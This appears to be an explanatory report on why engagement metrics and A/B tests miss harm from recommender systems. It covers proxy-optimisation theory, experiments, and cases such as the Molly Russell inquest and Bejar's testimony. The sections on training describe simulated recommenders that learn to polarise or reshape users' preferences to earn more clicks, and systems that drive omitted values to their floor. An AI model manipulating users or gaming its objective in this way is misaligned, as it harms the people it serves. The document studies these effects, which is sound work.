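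These objections mostly concern how to make decisions, and the two definitions may differ less in practice than they seem to. The two critics, Sarvet and Stensrud, argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that both definitions lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. A company can also report bounds on how many users lost without adopting a rule for how much those losses should count.

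### Rare cases, people who quit and late effects

An average can also hide a few severe losses among many small gains. Suppose a change makes 999 of every 1,000 users better off by 1 point on a 100-point scale of well-being, and makes the other user worse off by 50 points. The average gain is

(999 × 1 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.949.

If the harmed user had gained a point too, the average gain would have been 1 point. With 100,000 users on each version and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 0.18 points, more than three times the difference between 1 point and the actual average. The company would see a clear improvement and no sign that the change had badly hurt one user in a thousand.

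Counting severe cases separately works much better. If 100 of the 100,000 users on the old version have a severe loss for other reasons, and 200 on the new version do, the difference is nearly six times its standard error. But if such losses are ten times rarer, so that the counts are 10 and 20, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The company also has to record severe losses, most of which happen outside the app.

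An average rating can rise because unhappy users quit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users rate the old version 7 out of 10 and the other 100 rate it 3, for an average of 6.6. Under the new version, the 900 still rate it 7. The other 100 would now rate it 1, but they quit before the survey arrives. The survey average rises to 7.0, while the average across all 1,000 users has fallen to 6.4.

When analysts measure usage, they can include people who have left by counting their usage as zero minutes. But they can't tell how satisfied or healthy someone is from the fact that the person left. If the missing 100 could have given any score from 1 to 10, the true average for the new version lies between 6.4 and 7.3, so the survey can't show whether the change was an improvement. As Kallus points out, reweighting the data fixes this gap only if known characteristics explain who is missing. A fall in retention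 would be a sign that something was wrong, but not a certain one, because people also leave when they have found what they needed.

Other effects appear only after the test is over. In Bauer, Said and Zangerle's *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, a report on a 2024 research seminar, Bart Goethals, who works at both a university and a recommender company, warns that click-through rates in A/B tests often reflect only short-term behaviour. At the same seminar, Joseph Konstan called for experiments that follow people over time, partly because theory is too weak to predict long-term effects. A feed that keeps someone up half an hour later each night could do well in a two-week test but do that person considerable harm over a year. Short tests of assistants carry the same risk. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had done well in A/B tests.

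### Prevalence and users' own reports

The choice of what to average over matters too. Meta reports the safety of Facebook and Instagram partly through "prevalence", the share of all content views that are of content that breaks its rules. Its figures are low, but Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who later consulted for Instagram, thinks they badly understate what users experience.

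Some of the gap is arithmetic. Suppose 0.05% of views on a platform break the rules, and each user views 1,000 posts a week. If the bad posts are spread at random, the chance that a user sees at least one in a week is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

A rate of 0.05% per view is therefore compatible with a rate of 39% per user per week. If the same few people see most of the bad posts, prevalence stays the same and fewer users are affected, but those users have a much worse time.

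Bejar's evidence came from an internal survey called BEEF, for "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback". The Record describes it as a recurring survey about users' experiences in the previous week. Its sample was about 238,000 people. In Bejar (2023), *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, he told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of Instagram users surveyed had a negative experience in a week. Among users aged 13 to 15, the weekly figures were:

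| Experience in the past seven days | Share of 13- to 15-year-olds |
|---|---|
| Compared themselves negatively with others | 39.4% |
| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% (first reported as 24.4%) |

Bejar testified that only 1% of people who had a bad experience reported the content to the company, and that only 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. For every million users, that would mean 510,000 people who had a bad experience, 5,100 who reported the content and about 100 who got it taken down.

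Better enforcement of the rules would not close most of this gap. Bejar recalled that during his earlier period at Facebook, which ended in 2015, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not break company policy. The content looked harmless to outsiders in half of the experiences that teenagers rated most intense. For example, a friend's party photograph can upset someone who wasn't invited, and labeling the photograph would not capture that harm.

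In the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Meta spokesman Stone called it "absurd" to suggest that user surveys and prevalence metrics conflict, and said that Meta acts on both. He also noted that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances. The revision from 24.4% to 13% supports the broader point that survey figures depend heavily on method.

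Bejar made this argument to a jury in August 2026, when he testified for a group of US states suing Meta. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports his claim that Meta's culture made safety features practically impossible to deliver. Meta disputed all the accusations and pointed to its teen accounts and age checks, according to Képernyőidő's *A Meta korábbi biztonsági mérnöke szerint Zuckerberg hazudott* (2026).

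Prevalence is useful for measuring how well a company enforces its rules. The survey comes much closer to measuring harm, but it lacks a comparison. A teenager bullied by classmates on Instagram might have been bullied just as much on another app or at school. Comparing platforms helps a little. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey in which American teenagers on TikTok and Instagram described much more lost sleep and negative comparison than those on YouTube. But different teenagers may choose different platforms and use them for different things.

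Researchers who disagree about how much harm social media does still want more of this data. In *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026) call for measuring harm on each platform. Haidt blames social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health, while Hancock considers it one cause among many.

A company could get a proper comparison by putting the survey question into an A/B test. If the share of users with a bad week fell from 51% to 46%, the change would have helped on average. But the bounds would still allow for the change having caused a bad week for anywhere from 0 to 46% of users.

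### What longer tests and finer reports recover

Companies that run experiments know about many of these problems and have ways to reduce them. The most direct is to run longer tests. A company can keep a small random group on the old version for a year while everyone else gets each new release. This reveals slow effects such as lost sleep or growing annoyance, if the company measures them. Long tests have shown that demoting clickbait can eventually increase use. A lasting control group also gives every release the same baseline, which avoids the circularity in the tuberculosis example.

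But a year-long test is missing more data than a two-week test, because more people quit. Friends on the new version also affect users in the control group through their posts and habits. And the longer test still produces only two averages, so it doesn't narrow the bounds on the share of users who were harmed.

Waiting a year for every decision is impractical, so analysts look for surrogate outcomes, early measurements that predict later ones. If past experiments show that users who report regret in the first week tend to leave within a year, analysts might judge new changes by first-week regret. This works as long as new changes affect the later outcome through the surrogate in the same way as the old ones did. Pain relief in the first ten minutes might be a good predictor of healing for most burn treatments, but it would be misleading for ice, which relieves pain while deepening the burn.

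Reporting results by subgroup reveals the most about who lost. In the earlier example, it showed that long-standing users' satisfaction fell from 90% to 70%. The company could then keep them on the old version and give the new one only to new users. Overall satisfaction would rise to 75%, and the share who lost would be between zero and 15%.

Analyzing results by subgroup also has limits. An analyst who checks 100 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false alarms if the change does nothing. Small groups produce noisy results, and the characteristic that matters may be one the company doesn't record, such as a history of eating disorders. Analysts can also confuse the worst-off users with the worst-affected ones. A company can compare the unhappiest 1% of users on each version, but these are different people, and some would be unhappy with any version.

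One kind of counterfactual is easier to obtain. Nobody can rerun a person, but an auditor with enough access can rerun an algorithm. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, point out that a user's recommendations depend on the algorithm, the user's own history and other people's data. A feed full of dog videos may come from an algorithm that has trapped the user, or from a user who ignores everything else. They propose changing the inputs to find out, and define two metrics:

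- Reachability is the highest probability of getting a particular item that a user could achieve by changing a limited number of their own ratings. If a job seeker who wants to change industry keeps updating their profile and still never sees the new jobs, those jobs are unreachable.
- Stability measures how far a user's recommendations can move when a limited number of other users' data changes. A large movement means that a small group could manipulate what everyone else sees.

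Both metrics help separate the algorithm's contribution from the user's. They currently cover only the next recommendation for one user, and the stability test requires retraining the system on altered data, which few outsiders can do. They also don't measure how recommendations affect the user's wellbeing. An auditor could use them to establish that a teenager would have seen fewer diet videos under another algorithm, but not whether the teenager would have been better off.

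## What happens when a system is trained on a metric that omits harm

Training a system on a metric that omits harm can increase the harm to users, because training favours any change that raises the score, including changes that hurt them. If a company uses the metric only to grade a finished system, the harm goes unrecorded, but the grading doesn't cause it.

Suppose videos that recommend ice for burns hold viewers slightly longer than videos that recommend cool water. A feed trained on watch time will then tend to show more of the ice videos. This can happen without anyone at the company knowing that the advice is dangerous, or even that the videos are about burns. Companies also train assistants on users' ratings, which carries a similar risk.

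### The incomplete-proxy theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this kind of training must eventually leave people worse off. Their model has four parts:

- The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes that people value, such as relevance and safety. Each has a floor below which it can't fall.
- True utility *U* rises with every attribute.
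- All the attributes share one constraint, *C* ≤ 0, and *C* also rises with every attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute therefore means less of another.
- The system's objective is a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

The first result is that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the room this creates to raise the proxy.

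That might not be so bad if the floors are high. But under two conditions, the main theorem shows that optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility to or below any given level, however low. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the states satisfying both *C* ≤ 0 and *U* ≥ *u* must form a closed and bounded set for every *u*. Roughly, the second condition means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without the second condition, the guarantee of loss fails for some incomplete proxy.

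As a simple example, suppose a search engine has relevance *r* and safety *s*, neither below zero, with *r*² + *s*² ≤ 1, and its true value is *r* + *s*. Its developers train it on relevance alone.

| Stage of training | Relevance | Safety | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Highest true value | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Back to the starting value | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
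| Nearly finished | 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| Finished | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Early training helps users slightly, so a developer who checked then would be reassured. But the last 0.01 gain in relevance comes with a 0.14 drop in safety.

The loss stops at 1.00 here because safety can't fall below zero. With the constraint *eʳ* + *eˢ* ≤ 2 and no floor on safety, the loss has no limit. Relevance can approach 0.693 but never reach it, and lowering safety from −5 to −10 raises relevance by only 0.003.

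Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the developers maximise only the sum of the first two, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others. Total utility is 14.1, out of a possible 20. In the paper's simulation, utility first rises and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the developers choose.

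### When relevance and safety do not compete

The theorem depends on the shared constraint. If relevance and safety each had their own limit of 1, training on relevance would raise the search engine's relevance from 0.6 to 1 and leave its safety at 0.8, so its true value would rise to 1.8. The training still wouldn't protect safety, but lowering safety would not increase relevance.

The guarantee also fails if each further loss of safety allows at least as much extra relevance as the one before. Under the constraint *r* + *s* ≤ 1.4, relevance can rise by exactly as much as safety falls, so the value stays at 1.4.

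Search experiments suggest that helpfulness and avoiding harm sometimes compete. In the TREC misinformation track, reranking pages by relevance raised both the helpful and the harmful scores. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) reports that, among the leading automatic runs, the one with the lowest harmful score had a helpfulness score of only 0.006. That run avoided harmful pages by finding almost nothing, but runs that used the organisers' verdicts on the treatments did well on both scores. Part of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the other runs lacking this information.

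A system that is well short of its limits can therefore improve on both. The theorem describes the result of unlimited optimisation, but real training usually stops earlier. The theorem does not estimate how close any actual search engine or feed is to the point where further training does damage.

### Changing what users want

In the theorem, people's preferences stay fixed. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many recommendations, instead of just the next one, can also raise its score by changing those preferences.

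In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) say that a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it would make a different recommendation had it been trained in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences.

In a test of the idea on simulated users, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on anything else. Showing left-wing users right-wing articles, or right-wing users left-wing ones, makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side later, up to a limit of 75%.

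Tampering can increase total clicks when there are enough recommendations. If the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article stayed at 40%, 30 such articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that showing ten right-wing articles first is enough to raise that chance to 75%. Those ten get one click and the remaining 20, all left-wing, get 15, for a total of 16. With only 15 recommendations in all, the same plan would get fewer than five clicks, compared with six from showing only left-wing articles.

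For users on the left, the recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for users on the right. It left centrists alone, since nothing it showed could polarise them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, drawing on research about exposure to opposing views, so the result doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms. They also found that a crude alternative earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Tampering therefore gained little over this safer method, but repeated training kept producing tampering.

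*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a subtler change in users' tastes. Each user's taste is a point on a circle, and the points initially cluster around 130 degrees. Users gradually shift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. The simulation also makes users more predictable in certain parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from users who end up there.

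Researchers compared a short-horizon recommender, trained to maximise immediate engagement, with a long-horizon one. They then judged the same choices by users' initial tastes and by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
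| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement and drove users' tastes into one small region. An engagement metric would rank it first, even though the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting where manipulation would be rewarded, and that real preferences are more complex. Real users may also resist manipulation. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations so that their opinions can return to where they were. The paper cites surveys in which users describe choosing content strategically. But users can resist this way only if they notice that their opinions have shifted.

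### Value that engagement cannot register

Training on engagement can greatly reduce the value users get from recommendations, even if their tastes never change. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items at each visit, from which the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small share *p* of users and −1 to the rest. If *p* is 1%, one user in a hundred values them at 99.

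Engagement measures only whether the user picks something. Users do so 84% of the time when offered two popular items. Showing someone the perfect niche item can raise that to at most 100%, however much they love it, but replacing a popular item with a niche one lowers the rate to 76% for everyone else. Besbes and colleagues prove that when *p* is small enough, a platform maximising engagement should never show niche items.

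The proposed alternative first offers one item of each type, then keeps offering niche items only to users whose choices suggest they like them. If the platform counts each future visit as worth 1% less than the one before, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. It needs no new measurements because it relies on users' choices.

The 53.4% figure depends heavily on the assumption that a few users gain enormously. Most users get a slightly worse first visit. The loss under the engagement policy is also a missed benefit, since users can always decline both items. It counts as harm only if the policy is compared with the more varied feed.

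### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Evidence from real users is harder to get. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms in the spring of 2022. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen 10% of users until one appeared in the user's feed.

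The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that it showed them more once their response to the reminders revealed a demand the campaign had not created. The mix of videos in users' feeds changed for weeks afterwards, which supports this account. But games gained a larger share of the feed than celebrity entertainment did, so the explanation may be incomplete.

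The study shows how training on engagement can defeat an attempt to protect users. People watched a message telling them to go to bed, and the platform recorded their interest in its training data as a reason to show them more videos. The study didn't measure sleep or well-being, so it can't show that anyone was worse off.

### Constraints, penalties and revisions

The most direct remedy is to forbid the system from lowering anything the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system can hold every omitted attribute steady, a suitably defined proxy rises only when true utility does. In the earlier example, a search engine at (0.4, 0.8) could raise relevance to 0.6 without losing any safety, but one that starts at (0.6, 0.8) could not raise relevance any further under this rule. But to apply the rule, developers need a way to detect changes in safety, which the original metric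 did not provide.

A penalty allows some trade-off, but its weight matters. Suppose the developers maximise *r* + *λs*. Training ends at the best possible value, 1.41, when *λ* is 1, but at 1.34 when *λ* is 0.5, which is below the starting value of 1.40. Only a *λ* between 0.75 and 1.33 improves on the start, so training can make the system worse even when the objective includes safety, if safety gets too little weight.

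In the table from Carroll and colleagues, the penalised recommender got nearly a third less engagement than the long-horizon version but scored far higher when judged by users' other tastes. It did so partly because the researchers trained it on the same measures they used to evaluate it. Real platforms can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also tried a model that estimates them from past choices. That model put the unpenalised recommender's combined score at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, but still ranked the penalised one higher.

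*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that weighs clicks directly against harm and allows for changes in users' interests. On partly simulated film data, the method did better than the alternatives on both clicks and harm. A company using it would still have to identify the harmful items first.

Developers can also limit how hard the system optimises, an approach that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces through several earlier papers. Stopping the example at a relevance of 0.71 would be ideal, but a developer who sees only relevance cannot tell when to stop.

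Periodically revising the metric is more flexible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement if the system wastes nothing, changes slowly between reviews, and gets a new proxy at each review containing the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, relevance is the right target at first, and the reviewer should stop training when the two attributes are equal. If the review happens after relevance has passed 0.8, users will already be worse off. Facebook's changes to its engagement weights were revisions of this kind and relied on separate measurements of misinformation.

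Revising the metric is less reliable when the system has changed the people whose judgement guides the revision. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a recommender showed him some. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. Three recommendations total +100, so a system trained on the ratings he gives after each one will show him conspiracy theories and change what he wants. If its developers then ask him what he wants, he'll say he wants more conspiracy theories.

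Optimising each recommendation on its own would protect Bob, but it would also favour clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust appears only later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either left some incentive for unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical. The strictest permits only behaviour that every version of the user would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

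## What studies have found about harm from recommender systems

Simulations can show how a recommender trained on engagement might harm its users. It is harder to show that real recommenders cause harm, because a feed chooses content partly by what each person already watches. If a depressed teenager lingers on sad videos, the feed will supply more of them. Depression would then be correlated with watching sad videos even if the videos did no harm.

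Critics mostly allege four kinds of harm to users. Each needs a different comparison before anyone can blame the ranking.

| Alleged harm | Comparison that could show the ranking caused it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to content about self-harm or eating disorders | Remove such content from the recommendations of randomly chosen vulnerable users, then compare their health with that of others | Severe outcomes are rare, so the trial would have to be very large |
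| Compulsive use | Assign rankings at random, then compare how long people stay with how long they meant to stay | Long visits can also mean that people are enjoying themselves |
| Lower wellbeing | Assign rankings at random for months and survey people repeatedly | Unhappy people may quit, and their friends' feeds stay the same |
| Drift to extreme material | Replay one person's viewing history, then continue it with and without the recommendations | People also find such material through searches, subscriptions and links |

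Outsiders can rarely run these tests because the company controls the ranking. Many studies use easier methods instead, such as paying people to stop using an app. That measures the effect of the whole app, including messages and friends' photographs, rather than the effect of the ranking alone.

### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after viewing thousands of images about self-harm and suicide. According to evidence at her inquest in September 2022, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, including 2,100 about depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest had emailed her to suggest more images about depression.

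The senior coroner, Andrew Walker, found that Molly had become depressed, as many children her age do, and that this had worsened into a depressive illness. According to *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety*, published by the family's law firm, Leigh Day, he found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of them "selected and provided without Molly requesting them". He thought these periods had probably affected her badly. According to the Good Law Project, he considered it unsafe to record her death as suicide and attributed it to self-harm while she was suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content".

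An offline test of a recommender on Molly's history would have counted a success each time the algorithm correctly predicted that she would save a post about self-harm.

We can't tell from the inquest how much of the harm came from the ranking, because Molly found some of the material herself and nobody can know how she would have fared with a differently ranked feed. But the coroner examined her history closely and judged that material she hadn't asked for was part of the problem.

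Walker sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. He recommended that the government consider an independent regulator and new laws to protect children, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the companies had until 8 December 2022 to say what they would do and when, or explain why they would do nothing. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

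Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pattern in a larger group in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* They collected a month of TikTok recommendations, over a million videos, from 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. Videos promoting disordered eating were rare, but they were about 44 times as likely to appear in the feeds of people with eating disorders. The feed therefore matched vulnerable people with content that could be dangerous for them. The study doesn't establish that the videos made anyone worse, since the recommendations may reflect how people who were already ill used the app.

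### Paying people to leave

The best-known experiment on wellbeing is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to give up the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They then paid $102 to a randomly chosen group of the 1,661 people who would accept less than that to deactivate their accounts.

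Deactivating Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day and raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The researchers estimated that this was 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as therapy. People who deactivated also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. After the four weeks, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group did, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit.

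A larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller benefits from leaving social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, covers roughly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the other for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram benefit appeared mainly among women under 25.

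These effects are small, but they are averages, and the apps may affect people very differently. The 2020 paper also left out the roughly 40% of recruits who wanted more than $102, who may have been the most attached to Facebook or benefited the most from it. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. Someone who gives up an app alone may also miss what friends are arranging on it, so the experiments can't show what would happen if everyone left.

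### Changing the feed

Experiments that keep people on the app and change only the ranking better isolate the ranking's effect. The largest ran on Facebook and Instagram in late 2020 as a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly moved some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to a feed in date order for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023).

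One study found that showing posts in date order reduced the time people spent but increased the untrustworthy content they saw. On Facebook, the date-ordered feed contained much less uncivil content. Date order had no detectable effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

The paper's main outcomes were political, so this result, which defenders of ranking often cite, provides little evidence about most of the harms in the table. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the experiment probably contained less misinformation than usual.

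The result also depended on the platform, or perhaps on the direction of the change. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a date-ordered feed for seven weeks (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). Switching people from date order to the ranked feed increased their engagement and moved their views on several political issues to the right, while switching them the other way had no comparable effect.

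The likely reason is that people who used the ranked feed began following conservative activists it had shown them, and kept following them after the ranking was gone. The Meta experiment only switched the ranking off, for three months. If the ranking had already changed whom people followed and what they thought, that may not be enough to reveal those effects. A change of political opinion isn't in itself a harm, but a study of wellbeing would have the same problem.

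*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that changed the ranking of posts on X without the company's help. Before the 2024 US election, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, this had shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger and sadness.

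Two points is a modest change, but ten days is a short time. The audit of Twitter by Milli's team found that the ranking selected angrier posts, and this experiment adds evidence that such posts affect the people who read them. It also supports the view that companies could reduce the harm if they chose, since the researchers needed only a way to label hostile posts and a browser extension.

### Does YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

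*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the idea that YouTube draws people towards extremism. The researchers tracked comments on 349 channels and found that many commenters moved over time from milder channels to white nationalist ones. But comments don't show how a person arrived at a video. The recommendations the researchers collected also weren't personalised, so they differed from what a regular viewer would have seen.

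In 2019 YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less of what it calls borderline content, so later studies examined a different system from earlier ones. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group who had previously scored high on racial and gender resentment. They typically subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended videos from these channels to people who didn't subscribe, and those people rarely clicked when it did.

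The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations* (2023). Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 fake accounts on videos with a particular political slant and then followed the recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations, but recommendations from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, became more common, especially for accounts on the far right.

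These recommendations never exceeded 2.5% of the total, yet 36% of the accounts encountered at least one. The gap has the same cause as the one between Meta's prevalence figures and its survey of users. A company can truthfully say that such recommendations are rare even when over a third of accounts get them.

Fake accounts follow recommendations mechanically, unlike real people, so *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. The bots first watched the videos that a real person had watched. One bot then continued with that person's actual choices, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the difference was largest for people with the most partisan tastes.

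This is very close to the ideal design for measuring drift, and it is strong evidence against the simple claim that the algorithm pushes moderates to the extremes. But it compares recommendations with people's own choices, so a feed could be milder than what a committed extremist would choose and still supply more extreme videos than another ranking would. The bots also can't show whether years of recommendations shaped the tastes in the original viewing history.

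Recommendations seem to change what people watch more easily than what they think. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), nearly 9,000 people used a video site that resembled YouTube, with real videos and recommendations that the researchers had slanted. The slant affected what people watched but had little immediate effect on their opinions. It is unknown whether this would hold after a year.

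On current evidence, YouTube's recommendations rarely introduce people to extremist channels, and most of the remaining risk falls on people who already watch them. An average over all users would barely reflect this group.

### Similar relevance, half the exposure

*Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (Coupette, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) shows that two sets of recommendations can score almost the same for relevance and still lead to very different amounts of harmful content. Part of the evidence is YouTube data from Ribeiro's team.

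They treat each video as a point with links to the videos recommended after it. A simulated viewer watches a video, stops with probability α, and otherwise follows one of the links at random. Each video *i* has a harm cost *c(i)* between 0 and 1. If *p(i, j)* is the chance of going from video *i* to video *j*, the expected harm from starting at *i* is

*e(i)* = *c(i)* + Σ *p(i, j)* × *e(j)*.

The total exposure is the sum of the exposure from each starting video. The Gamine algorithm replaces one recommendation at a time, choosing the swap that reduces this total most. It can also exclude any swap that pushes the NDCG of a video's recommendations below a chosen floor.

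With the floor at 0.95, 100 swaps halved the exposure. The test network had 40,415 videos and 202,075 recommendations, so Gamine changed about one recommendation in 2,000.

A hypothetical example shows how so few swaps can have such a large effect. Suppose a popular video has five equally likely recommendations, and viewers have a 5% chance of stopping after each video they watch. Each recommendation then has a 19% chance of being watched next. If one of them leads to a cluster of harmful videos that recommend only each other, viewers who enter the cluster will watch an average of 20 harmful videos. That one link therefore adds an average of 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 harmful video views each time someone watches the popular video.

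Replacing the link with a safe but somewhat less relevant video lowers the list's NDCG only to 0.96, if the original five had gains of 1 and the replacement, in fifth place, has a gain of 0.7. NDCG is calculated separately for each list, so it misses harm that builds up from one list to the next.

Coupette and colleagues also tried strategies simpler than Gamine. Starting with the most visited videos and redirecting their worst links worked nearly as well, but starting with the links to the most harmful videos worked poorly. They infer that some very prominent videos had recommendations leading to harmful content.

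The results depend on the data and on which content is labeled harmful. On a collection of news articles, each swap had a much smaller effect, and the NDCG floor made almost no difference. When the researchers counted antifeminist content as harmful, an earlier method could not improve its own measure of harm at all.

The viewers in this study were simulated and followed links wherever they led, whereas Chen's team found that people who don't subscribe to extremist channels rarely click on them. Halving exposure in the simulation might therefore do much less for real viewers. The result is still good evidence that NDCG can miss a reduction in harm, because a developer looking only at that metric would see a drop of at most 5% and wouldn't see that exposure had fallen.

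### The dispute over teenagers

Most of the experiments on feeds and deactivation studied adults, but the most heated debate is about teenagers. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, argues that social media is a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Rates of depression among American girls rose sharply after about 2012, as smartphones became common, and heavy users of social media are more likely to be depressed than light users.

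Neither fact establishes a cause. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) provides better evidence by comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. There were also signs that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

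This is probably the best causal evidence for Haidt's position, but it gives little support to the case against ranking, because Facebook introduced its News Feed only in September 2006, when the college rollout was ending. If the site made students unhappy before then, it did so mostly through profiles and photographs that they looked up themselves.

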